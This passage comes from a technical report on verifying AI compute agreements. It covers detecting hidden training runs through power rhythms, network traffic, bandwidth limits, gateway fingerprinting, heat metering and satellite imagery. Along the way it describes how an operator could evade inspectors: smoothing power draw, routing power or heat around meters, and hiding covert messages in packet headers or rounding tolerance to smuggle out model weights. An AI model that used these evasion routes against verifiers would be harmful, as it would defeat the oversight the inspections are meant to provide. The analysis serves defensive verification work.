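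Some honest AI work may also draw power in a repeating cycle. A group of servers that only processes prompts could develop one under steady demand, and so could servers running a large batch of tests on a finished model. The A100 also has a power-management loop that cycles at 0.31–0.45 hertz when its load varies. That loop should matter less in a large building because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized.

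Gravitational-wave detectors also pick up periodic signals from their own equipment, so astronomers keep a list of known frequencies to ignore. Inspectors could compile such a list for each building, but an operator who learned what was on it could adjust its training so that the power draw rose and fell at one of those frequencies. It would be safer for inspectors to have the operator briefly switch off the equipment suspected of causing the rhythm and then check whether the rhythm stops.

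The tracker is also less useful where an agreement permits small training runs. Power draw has a regular cadence during permitted runs too, and that cadence alone doesn't show how many operations a run will perform.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Many operators now have an innocent reason to flatten these swings. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a load that fluctuates at the same frequency can damage equipment. Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, identifies fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 hertz as a cause of oscillations across the eastern US grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Fuller's employer, Southern Company, limits a facility's fluctuations in that range to 10 megawatts. The 4.5-megawatt run could swing by its entire power and stay within that limit, so an operator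 could comply without hiding anything. But equipment that operators buy to meet such limits may flatten the load much further than required.

One way to smooth the power draw is to store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the power supplies in its GB300 racks contain capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. In a test that involved training a language model, they cut peak demand on the grid by 30% and largely removed rapid variation.

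Suppose a GPU draws 1,200 watts for two-thirds of each second and 30% less for the rest. Its average is 1,080 watts, so leveling the load means supplying the extra 120 watts during the high-power phase, or 80 joules. The capacitors' 65 joules could remove most of that swing. A ten-second cycle would need 800 joules, which calls for batteries. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply with both capacitors and batteries, which turns a sudden 80% drop in the rack's power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. At a larger scale, SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus data center in Memphis.

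The other approach is to keep the GPUs busy during the dips. Meta runs meaningless calculations alongside training, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this completely removed the training pulses from the power of a region-scale cluster while slowing the work by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that reacts within a few milliseconds. Oracle prefers this software partly because the smoothing features built into some NVIDIA racks last only one to two years, depending on use. NVIDIA's GB200 can also hold its power above a chosen minimum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting that minimum to 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

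Meta's experience is hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which filling the dips never hid training from the tracker. Meta's power draw might still have a faint rhythm that is invisible on a graph but strong enough for the tracker to follow. Or the simulations might underestimate how well this kind of software works. Running the tracker on a power recording from a cluster that uses it would settle the question, but no one appears to have published that test.

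### Where to put a second meter

If the operator uses energy storage to smooth out the power rhythm of training, the verifier can still detect that rhythm by measuring power between the storage and the computers. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because a battery that flattens a one-second cycle has to charge and discharge once a second.

| Type of smoothing | Position of the second meter |
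|---|---|
| Batteries for the whole site | Between the batteries and the computing halls, or on the batteries' own connection |
| Central backup batteries | Between the backup system and the racks |
| Capacitors or batteries in each rack | Inside the rack, between its power supplies and its servers |
| Extra calculations or a minimum power level on the GPU | None, because the chip itself draws steady power |

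Site batteries are the easiest case for a verifier, since a few extra meters would cover them, but Choukse and colleagues conclude that the rack is the best place for storage. NVIDIA says that power inside its GB300 racks still fluctuates, so a meter there should detect the rhythm of training. However, a site with 71,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would have almost 1,000 racks to meter.

As with probes on individual chips, the verifier could meter a random sample of racks and conceal which meters were active. A run on 3,200 GPUs would fill about 45 racks, so 100 metered racks would almost certainly include at least one of them. The signal would be clear because it wouldn't be mixed with the power draw of other work in the building.

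A second meter does not help against extra calculations on the GPUs themselves. These calculations would add to the total electricity use, and they do not change the exchange of gradients between chips.

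## Comparing network traffic with declared work

An operator can smooth the power draw of a training run without reducing the amount of data its chips exchange. Network taps can measure this traffic, and the verifier can compare it with the amount the declared work should produce. The expected amount depends on how the operator splits the model and its training examples across the chips.

### Traffic from training and inference

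A cluster has three kinds of connection. Inside a server, links such as NVLink connect the chips and can carry terabytes a second. Network cards and switches connect the servers at around 100 gigabytes (GB) a second. A separate network connects the cluster to storage and the outside world. It carries customers' requests, the replies, training data and saved copies of models.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of splitting the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples, and the copies average their gradients before every weight update. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer and combine their partial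 results before moving on. Large training runs usually use all three.

Inference has no backward pass and no weight update, so it produces only some of this traffic.

| Way of splitting | Traffic in training | Traffic in inference | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model, once per update | None between copies | Between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward, equally large gradients back | Activations forward | Between servers |
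| Tensor parallelism | Four exchanges per layer | Two exchanges per layer | Inside a server |

The timing of the traffic also differs between types of parallelism. For a small model on eight GPUs, Avesani and colleagues estimate that tensor parallelism would exchange 50 megabytes (MB) every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. Data parallelism would exchange 256 MB, but only once per update. Studies they cite describe training traffic as repetitive bursts that last milliseconds, with little traffic while the chips compute.

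### Gradients compared with text

Take a model with 70 billion weights and two-byte gradients, which add up to 140 GB. In the usual method for large exchanges, called ring all-reduce, the copies pass pieces of the gradients around a ring. With p copies, each one sends

2 × (p − 1)/p × 140 GB per update.

That is 140 GB with two copies and 269 GB with 25, and it approaches 280 GB as the number grows.

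The hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the example site used about 3,200 accelerators, enough for 25 copies of the model on 128 accelerators each. If the run updates the weights every five seconds, each group of 128 sends an average of about 54 GB a second. Five seconds is realistic for a large run, since Scher and Thiergart calculate 6.2 seconds for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

A chatbot service that produces a million tokens a second sends only about 4 MB of text a second, at four bytes per token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a chip of the H100's generation can produce 2,000 tokens a second. On that assumption, a group of 128 chips would send about 1 MB of text a second, less than one fifty-thousandth of the training traffic.

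Real services can send much more data than the text itself. Many send each token separately with about 200 bytes of labels, which would raise the group's output to 51 MB a second. That is still a thousandth of the training traffic.

### Traffic that contradicts a declaration of inference

Copies of a chatbot answer separate requests and don't need to communicate with each other. If an operator declares 25 independent copies, the verifier should therefore question any of the following:

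- repeated exchanges of about 140 GB between the copies
- exchanges that start in many groups at once, at regular intervals, regardless of how many customers are using the service
- pipeline traffic that is equally heavy in both directions
- model-sized files going from the chips to storage

A single 140 GB transfer to each group would be normal, because the operator has to load the model. But running a chatbot doesn't change its weights, so the operator would have no reason to keep saving new versions of them.

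The difference is much smaller inside a group, because a single copy of a chatbot may also span several servers. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. If the operator puts half the layers on one set of servers and half on another, the first set sends the second 16 kilobytes for every token, about 4,000 times the size of the token's text. At 256,000 tokens a second, this comes to 4.2 GB a second, about a thirteenth of the gradient traffic.

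Splitting every layer between two servers would require 160 exchanges per token, and each server would send about 670 GB a second. This would be an odd and inefficient choice, but it shows that inference can produce more traffic than gradients do. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their specialized parts, add traffic in both training and inference.

The operator should declare how it splits each model, and the verifier should put its taps around the whole group of chips that holds one copy. All the heavy inference traffic then stays inside the group, and only requests, replies and occasional loading of weights should cross the boundary. Traffic measurements are better for identifying the type of work than for counting operations, and in the V100 experiment they did not improve the operation estimates.

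### Limiting the bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that traffic patterns alone would expose a determined state. They listed traffic between servers among the measurements that an operator could probably afford to fake. They had more confidence in their proposal to limit bandwidth physically, since an operator can't send gradients quickly over a slow link, however well it disguises them.

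Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Each group would need to send 131 GB of gradients a second in training, about 1.5 million times the 85 KB of tokens it would receive a second in inference. To allow for better training methods, they assume that future runs could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which would reduce the training traffic to about 13 MB a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) a second in each direction, which leaves room for the tokens but would slow even this more efficient training about 100-fold.

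Pipeline parallelism would not get around the limit. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this purpose could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with strong compression. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 2,000 times the higher rate.

The limit would also restrict permitted work. Loading the Llama model over such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need an occasional fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might not fit within the limit. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden radio links, possibly by enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks the signals.

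### Training that communicates rarely

The difference between training and inference traffic is shrinking because developers want to train models across distant data centers. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps and then shares only the overall change in its weights. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that such methods have cut communication by a factor of up to 500 for models with up to 10 billion weights. It adds that few studies have tested how well the resulting models perform practical tasks after fine-tuning.

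Training with less communication can produce a worse model, but doesn't always. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With two machines, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.1. DiLoCo reached 35.4 when the machines exchanged updates every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. A new variant reached 35.5 while moving 6.7 GB in total, compared with DiLoCo's 94 GB. With four machines, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training when the machines exchanged updates every 128 steps.

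*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a test with a much larger model, with 107 billion weights, trained over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary training processed 10.4 tokens a second, while the new method processed 3,728. The model's prediction error was noticeably higher with the new method, at 4.20 instead of 3.90.

Operators can also shrink each update. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and concluded that updates need between 1 and 5 bits per value, instead of the usual 16. The evidence for 1 bit is weak, because it comes from the early training of a language model with 70 million weights, and 1 bit was not enough for a smaller model that Reddy trained to completion. Reddy also found that missing 2% of the exchanges did little harm, so a verifier couldn't stop such a run by briefly interrupting its connections.

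Applying these savings to the 70-billion-weight example gives:

| Work on a group of 128 accelerators | Average data sent |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, text only | 1 MB/s |
| Chatbot, each token in its own package | 51 MB/s |
| Ordinary training | 54 GB/s |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | 108 MB/s |
| The same, with 5 bits per value | 35 MB/s |
| The same, with 1 bit per value | 8 MB/s |

Nobody appears to have shown that the last two would produce a good model of this size. If they did, the training would send less data than an ordinary chatbot that packages every token separately. The verifier could restore some of the difference by requiring the operator to add the packaging outside the tapped area.

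A bandwidth limit would still help. At 17 bits per token, the figure Scher and Thiergart use, this chatbot needs about 4.4 megabits a second. A link with just that capacity would be 15 times too slow for the 1-bit training, so the copies could exchange updates only about every 7,700 steps, compared with roughly every 500 in these tests.

Timing is becoming less informative too. In *NoLoCo* (2025), copies of the model exchange updates only within small subgroups, never all together. It learned at least as fast as DiLoCo in tests with up to 6.8 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, while each group of chips trains at its own pace. Its reported performance is comparable to ordinary training. The method is meant to keep a run going when chips fail, but it also removes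 the simultaneous burst of traffic that a verifier would look for.

Methods like these make it easier to split a run among several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on many small clusters, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s and a 100-megabit-per-second consumer internet connection. Sending one 5-bit update of the 70-billion-weight model over such a connection would take about an hour.

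*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking for training runs split across clusters by monitoring how much data each cluster sends and to which internet addresses. This would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information, because each would see only its own part of the run. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that internet providers look for suspicious transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might evade detection.

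### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Besides measuring volume and timing, a tap can record a hash of all the data that passes. The operator must later show that its declared work produces exactly the same data, so even a small amount of unexplained traffic is suspicious. Cankaya and colleagues propose doing this at a gateway that all traffic between a data center and the outside world would have to pass through. The gateway would sit just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the public internet.

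Hashing the contents isn't enough, because an operator could hide messages in the way it sends them. Every internet connection has a port number, for example, and a sender who chose between two ports could pass one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, this would add up to about 10 MB a day. The gateway removes such choices before the traffic goes on:

1. The operator and verifier each generate random numbers in advance and commit to them before revealing them. The gateway combines the two sets, so neither side controls the result.
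2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, using the shared random numbers or a fixed value such as zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right place.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

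Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fiber without electronics, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can therefore check that the verifier receives only correct hashes.

The verifier can later choose any hash and ask the operator to explain it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the first two replies have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends both requests and both replies to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks whether they give the same hash. The verifier sees only the result of this check. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

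Cankaya and colleagues calculate that storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The operator would keep these records, and the verifier would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes. Sending several tokens in each package would reduce both storage requirements. It would also protect customers' privacy, because a verifier could identify a token sent alone by hashing all 200,000 or so possible tokens.

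### What the gateway would miss

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation so far. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs might send about 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they say the complete system still needs testing, including by security specialists who try to defeat it.

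The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's replies. Rounding can differ slightly when the same model runs again, so the check has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use that tolerance to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such a message could carry 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed, this is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days or the 140 GB model in about eight hours.

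The channel might even have enough capacity for training across sites. If a site sent one 1-bit update of the 70-billion-weight model to a central server every 500 steps, it would need about 35 megabits a second. In practice the operator would have less capacity than estimated, because chips used for training can't also serve customers at full speed. Repeating the computation exactly would close this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes this possible for a large production model.

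The gateway also does not stop hidden training within the data center. It is meant to keep the results from leaving, and it does not limit hidden messages coming in. An operator could still use a secretly trained model inside the building and send out something short but valuable, such as the answer to a research question. The design also assumes that data has no other way out, so inspectors would have to check for signals sent by radio or through the power lines.

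### Tapping the connections inside

To find hidden training within the building, the verifier needs taps between the servers or between the chips. Links between chips are the hardest to tap. Baker and colleagues explain that NVLink is proprietary and that manufacturers package memory together with the chips, so tapping these links would require redesigned hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss traffic that stays inside a server.

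Recording the full contents of the traffic is difficult even between servers. At 100 GB a second, one tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier would have to store random samples or process the data immediately. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator could decrypt the samples on chips under its own supervision, or stop using confidential-computing mode during normal work. But encryption doesn't hide the volume or timing of the traffic, and a device that only counts bytes needs very little storage. Counting the bytes that pass between groups of 128 chips would be a practical first step, and would reveal ordinary large-scale training.

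Comparing the contents of the traffic with the declared work would be more informative. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps also sample the low-level programs sent to the GPUs, so the verifier can rerun some of them on trusted chips. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues also suggest using the taps to fill most of a cluster's memory with known data and then asking for it back. A correct answer would show that the cluster had little memory left for an undeclared model at that moment.

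## Comparing cooling load with electricity

A hidden cable or generator could supply a data center with power that bypasses the verifier's electricity meter, but the heat from that power would still have to leave the building. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the light they send out through optical fibers carries away a negligible share. If more heat leaves the computing halls than the metered electricity could produce, the halls probably have another source of power.

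### Calculating the heat flow

In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps send cool water to the servers and the water comes back warmer. The heat it removes is

heat flow = coolant mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

The specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of coolant by 1 °C, about 4,190 joules for water. Removing 10 megawatts with water that warms by 10 °C therefore takes

10 million watts ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 240 kilograms per second.

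The temperature rise is the difference between two thermometers. If they misjudge it by 0.1 °C, the heat reading is off by 1%, or 100 kilowatts, which is enough to run about 70 accelerators at the example site. A 1% error in the flow rate would have the same effect. If these errors are independent of each other and of a 0.5% error in the electricity meter, they combine to

√(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5%, or 150 kilowatts.

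Comparing cooling load with electricity could reliably reveal an unmetered load of about 490 kilowatts (350 accelerators) or more, given the same 5% rates of false alarms and missed detections as in the site's error budget.

The 100-megawatt example site would need ten such cooling loops. The smallest detectable load for the whole site would be about 1.6 megawatts if the ten loops' errors were independent, and 4.9 megawatts if the errors were identical. This test doesn't use the declaration, so errors in predicting the energy of the declared work don't affect it.

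### How accurate heat meters are

A heat meter combines a flow sensor, a pair of temperature sensors and a calculator. Utilities use such meters to bill customers for heating, so there are published limits on their errors. OIML's *Heat meters* (2002), a model regulation from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives a formula for each part. For a class 2 meter that can measure differences as small as 3 °C, running at its full rated flow with a 10 °C rise, the limits are:

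| Part of the meter | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| Flow sensor | 2.0% |
| Pair of temperature sensors | 1.4% |
| Calculator | 0.8% |
| Whole meter | 4.2% |

OIML had not yet set final limits for the more accurate class 1, but its provisional formula for large pipes gives 3.2%. Countries that set a separate limit for meters already in service must make it twice as large, or 8.4% for the class 2 meter.

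These are the largest errors a meter is allowed to have, and careful calibration could probably make them smaller. A verifier who relied only on the class 2 limit would have to accept a heat reading up to 4.7% above the electricity reading, after allowing for the electricity meter's error, or 470 kilowatts on the 10-megawatt loop.

The error also depends on how the operator runs the pumps. Doubling the flow halves the temperature rise for the same heat, and a smaller rise is harder to measure. The class 2 limit would be 5.4% for a rise of 5 °C and 3.6% for a rise of 20 °C. An agreement could set a minimum temperature rise to stop operators from making the measurement less accurate.

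Installing an accurate meter may mean opening the pipes. Sensors strapped to the outside are easier to add to an existing building, but the European heat-meter standard published by Slovenia's standards body (SIST, 2022) doesn't cover surface-mounted temperature sensors. The verifier should also test samples of the coolant, because many systems add antifreeze. This lowers the heat each liter can carry by a few percent, so a meter set for the wrong mixture would give wrong readings. OIML requires meters to have seals that show any attempt to open or adjust them.

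Nuclear inspectors can use the same kind of measurement at research reactors. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verifying the Research*, a monitor measures coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium a reactor produces.

### What heat adds to the electricity reading

Measuring heat is most useful for detecting electricity that bypasses the meter, or a meter that someone has altered to read low. It can also show when the computers used energy from a battery, because the heat appears when the battery discharges into the servers, not when it charges.

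Measuring the cooling load adds almost no information about the number of operations beyond what the electricity data provides. A joule produces the same heat whatever the chip used it for, so even a perfect heat meter would not reduce the uncertainty about energy per operation.

The cooling water's temperature also changes too slowly to show the repeated dips in power during training. Suppose the 10-megawatt loop holds 100 cubic meters of water. If power dips by 30% for a third of a second while the chips exchange gradients, the water's temperature would change by only about 0.002 °C. The metal in the servers and pipes would smooth the change further.

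No published study appears to have tested whether cooling data can reveal hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues mention a thermal camera beside the rack as a possible sensor, but they studied only power and left the other channels to future work. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) notes that measurements of an AI data center's cooling electricity, synchronized with its other readings, are rarely public. A verifier therefore can't look up how closely heat and electricity match at honest sites, and would have to measure this during a trial period.

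### Heat that leaves late or by another route

The two readings will not match from minute to minute even at an honest site. Water, metal and concrete absorb heat when the load rises and release it when the load falls, so the verifier should compare totals over hours or days. The full balance is

metered electricity + unmetered electricity = heat removed + increase in stored heat.

Some sites have large tanks of chilled water, which can delay the heat much longer. A tank holding 5,000 cubic meters could absorb about 58 megawatt-hours while warming by 10 °C, or almost 12 hours of heat from the 5-megawatt surplus in the opening example. But the tank must cool down before it can absorb more, so over 90 days an average of only 27 kilowatts could go undetected this way. Placing the heat meter between the computers and the tank would avoid the delay.

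The electricity used by the cooling equipment is a poorer guide to heat. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model* explains that a cooling system can use the building's thermal inertia to change when it draws power without affecting the computing. A chiller might switch on only when the water passes an upper temperature limit, then run until the water reaches a lower one, so it could be off while the servers are at full load.

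The verifier also has to measure heat and electricity for the same equipment. A chiller that uses 2 megawatts of electricity to remove 10 megawatts of heat from the halls releases 12 megawatts of heat outdoors. If the verifier compared that outdoor heat with the servers' electricity alone, an operator who had hidden nothing would appear to be hiding 2 megawatts.

Measuring heat outdoors is difficult, especially if the site uses evaporative cooling. A cooling tower loses much of its heat by turning water into vapor, which doesn't warm the air by a matching amount. If evaporation removed all the heat from the 10-megawatt loop, it would use about 350 cubic meters of water a day. The site's water bill could provide a rough check, although the share of heat that leaves by evaporation changes with the weather. A meter on the water flowing from the halls to the tower avoids this problem.

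Weather has a smaller effect inside. If a well-insulated building has 20,000 square meters of walls and roof, and the air outside is 15 °C warmer, roughly 0.1 megawatts of heat would leak in, about 0.1% of the example site's load. Ventilation matters more, because even liquid-cooled servers usually give off some heat to the air. If fans blow the air outside, the water meter doesn't measure the heat in that air.

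An operator could remove heat from hidden chips by a route the verifier doesn't measure, such as a separate cooling loop or a pipe that carries some of the warm water around the meter. The main heat reading could then still match the metered electricity, so inspectors would need to trace the pipes and vents as well as the power cables. Removing 5 megawatts with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 400 cubic meters of air a second, which requires large fans and openings that are hard to conceal from someone walking around the building.

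Reused heat is easier to account for. If a site sells heat to a town's heating network, the verifier has to add that heat to the total, but the buyer probably has its own meter. An operator would have trouble exaggerating the sales if the buyer's records were available. Understating the sales would be more useful for hiding extra power, so the verifier should also meter the pipe that carries heat to the network.

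### Temperature readings and thermal cameras

Temperature alone is a poor substitute for a heat measurement, because cooling systems are designed to keep temperatures steady. A hall could double its load and stay at 25 °C if its pumps doubled the flow of water. Chip temperatures may give more information about the work, but the sensors are inside the operator's chips.

Thermal cameras can help show whether generators are running. At xAI's data center in Memphis, ordinary aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines with a total capacity of 422 megawatts, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). The company had applied for permits for only 15. Thermal images from a flight over the site then showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video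 Shows* (2025). As in a treaty inspection, outsiders compared a company's paperwork with physical evidence.

In early 2026 the news outlet Floodlight used a drone to do the same at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. *Inside the reporting*, by Gillies, describes how a reporter launched the drone from a resident's yard across the street. Three outside experts helped interpret the images, and Floodlight concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. Official emails showed that the site had 27 turbines without permits.

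The images in both cases showed which turbines were hot, but not how much power each was producing. A verifier could use such images to decide which generators to inspect, but would need a meter to measure their output. Both sites also had their turbines outdoors, where a camera could see them.

### What satellites have detected

Satellite photographs can give a rough estimate of a site's cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group counts the cooling units and fans outside a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates the power of the computers inside. About 80% of the group's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

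The method depends on recognizing the equipment. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans, though they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Even a good estimate gives only the capacity of the cooling equipment, not how much is in use. For a 100-megawatt site, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts, which is too wide to reveal a 5-megawatt surplus.

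Thermal satellites can show activity at a data center. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows which rooftop chillers and transformers were active and which were dormant, but gives no estimate of the heat in megawatts. The image was already old when it was released, since it came from the company's first satellite, whose camera had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. A replacement is now in orbit, and the first images in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) show three energy sites, none of them a data center.

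Finding a secret site from its heat is harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for this, because AI chips give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because they expect that a state could fairly easily hide the differences between cooling equipment for AI chips and for ordinary servers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s also needs only about 6 megawatts. A thermal image might show that a building is active without showing that it contains AI chips.

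*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a state putting 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would release 150–200 megawatts of heat into the sea. The heat formula gives the resulting warming if the ocean current is treated as the coolant flow. The paper assumes that 200 megawatts mixes into a stretch of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. A current of 0.17 meters a second, which is slower than coastal currents usually are, would then keep the warming to 0.3 °C, within the sea's natural variation.

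Releasing 150 megawatts of heat into a calm lake could warm its surface by about 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer if the heat stayed in the upper 10 meters. Satellites have tracked warm water for up to 100 kilometers from a nuclear plant in South Korea, but that plant produces about 5,900 megawatts and releases its warm water at the surface. Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal detection of an underwater cluster is unlikely outside shallow, calm water. They think satellites would have a better chance of spotting the ships that lay its cables or service it. They also consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place because a state could more easily disguise a data center on land as an ordinary industrial building.

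## Combining the measurements and acting on a mismatch

A verifier with several instruments needs a rule for readings that are each slightly too high. Suppose that electricity, network traffic and heat are all 1.5 standard deviations above the values predicted from the declaration, where one standard deviation is the typical size of an honest error. None reaches the 1.645 standard deviations needed to trigger an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. An honest site would produce a reading this high about 7% of the time for any one of the three measurements, but all three at once could be much rarer.

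### Adding the excesses together

A simple joint test adds the excesses and divides by the standard deviation of their sum. If there are n channels and every pair has correlation ρ,

combined excess = sum of the excesses ÷ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means one channel's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means the errors always rise and fall together. The three excesses add up to 4.5.

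| Correlation between each pair | Combined excess | How often an honest site would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5/√3 ≈ 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.5/√6 ≈ 1.8 | 3% |
| 1 | 4.5/3 = 1.5 | 7% |

A verifier who assumes the measurements are independent when their correlation is 0.5 will accuse honest operators too often. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would give 5%.

Adding the channels' excesses works well when hidden training raises every reading a little. It works less well when a disguise hides the excess in two channels and leaves the third 3 standard deviations too high, because the combined excess is then only 3/√3, or about 1.7. Testing each channel separately would catch this easily, since a threshold of about 2.1 for each of three independent channels keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The verifier could run both tests if it made each a little stricter.

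### Errors that the channels share

The verifier predicts both electricity use and heat from the declared operations and an estimate of the energy each operation uses. If that estimate is too low, both readings will look too high.

In the error budget for the 100-megawatt example site, the two prediction errors of 1% combine to 1.4% and affect both channels. The electricity meter adds an error of 0.5% and the heat measurement adds about 1.4%, so the two residuals have a correlation of 0.67. Even with the best possible weighting, adding the heat reading would reduce the standard error of the excess only from 1.50% to 1.49%. Heat measurements can't correct a bad prediction, but they are still useful for finding power that bypasses the electricity meter.

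The predicted network traffic doesn't depend on energy per operation, so traffic is a more independent check. The prediction still depends on the declaration. If an operator served 9,000 requests but recorded 8,000 by mistake, the measured electricity, heat and traffic would all be higher than predicted.

The rhythm of the power draw is a better measurement to combine with the energy total, because the rhythm test doesn't use the predicted total. The two also provide different information. Kimpson and colleagues note that where an agreement permits small training runs, the verifier would need the energy total to tell which run a rhythm belongs to and how large that run is.

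The verifier could estimate the correlations during a trial period of permitted work, but this would take a long time. If 12 weekly readings gave a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from −0.1 to 0.8. A year of weekly readings would narrow the range to about 0.3–0.7. Even a year of readings would not reveal an error that stays the same every week, so the verifier would also need to compare several sites.

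Some checks also have conflicting requirements. Baker and colleagues describe one method that assumes training runs as fast as possible and another that assumes it never repeats an operation. Fast training programs often repeat operations to save memory, so an honest operator could fail one check by satisfying the other.

### Comparing meters with each other

The verifier can avoid prediction errors by comparing a meter with the meters downstream of it on the same supply. Any power that passes the upstream meter but none of the downstream ones must be leaving the supply between them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studied this kind of energy balance as a way to find small undeclared AI clusters on the US electricity grid.

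On the California Institute of Technology's campus, a pair of power meters, one on each side of a transformer, agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, although each was rated accurate only to 0.5%. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. With meters at several levels of the campus's electrical network, switching on such a cluster would cause a jump five to seven times the usual background variation.

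The Canadian utility BC Hydro used the same principle against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the illegal loads, which Parshall estimates at 20–40 kilowatts each, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%.

Comparing a data center's building and server meters in this way would still miss hidden work on a metered server. Parshall suggests combining grid measurements with power monitoring inside declared sites, but leaves this for future work.

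### Whether one disguise can satisfy every measurement

Each known disguise fools some measurements and leaves or creates evidence in others.

| Disguise | What it can satisfy | What could still expose it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven work per training step | Rhythm at the building meter, in 13% of simulated day-long runs | Electricity and heat totals, network traffic | 93% more computation |
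| Batteries between the chips and the meter | Rhythm at the building meter | A meter on the batteries, or between them and the chips | Equipment, wear and energy losses |
| Declared work that uses unusually little energy | Electricity and heat totals | Re-execution at a known clock speed | Slower declared work, or restrictions on its data |
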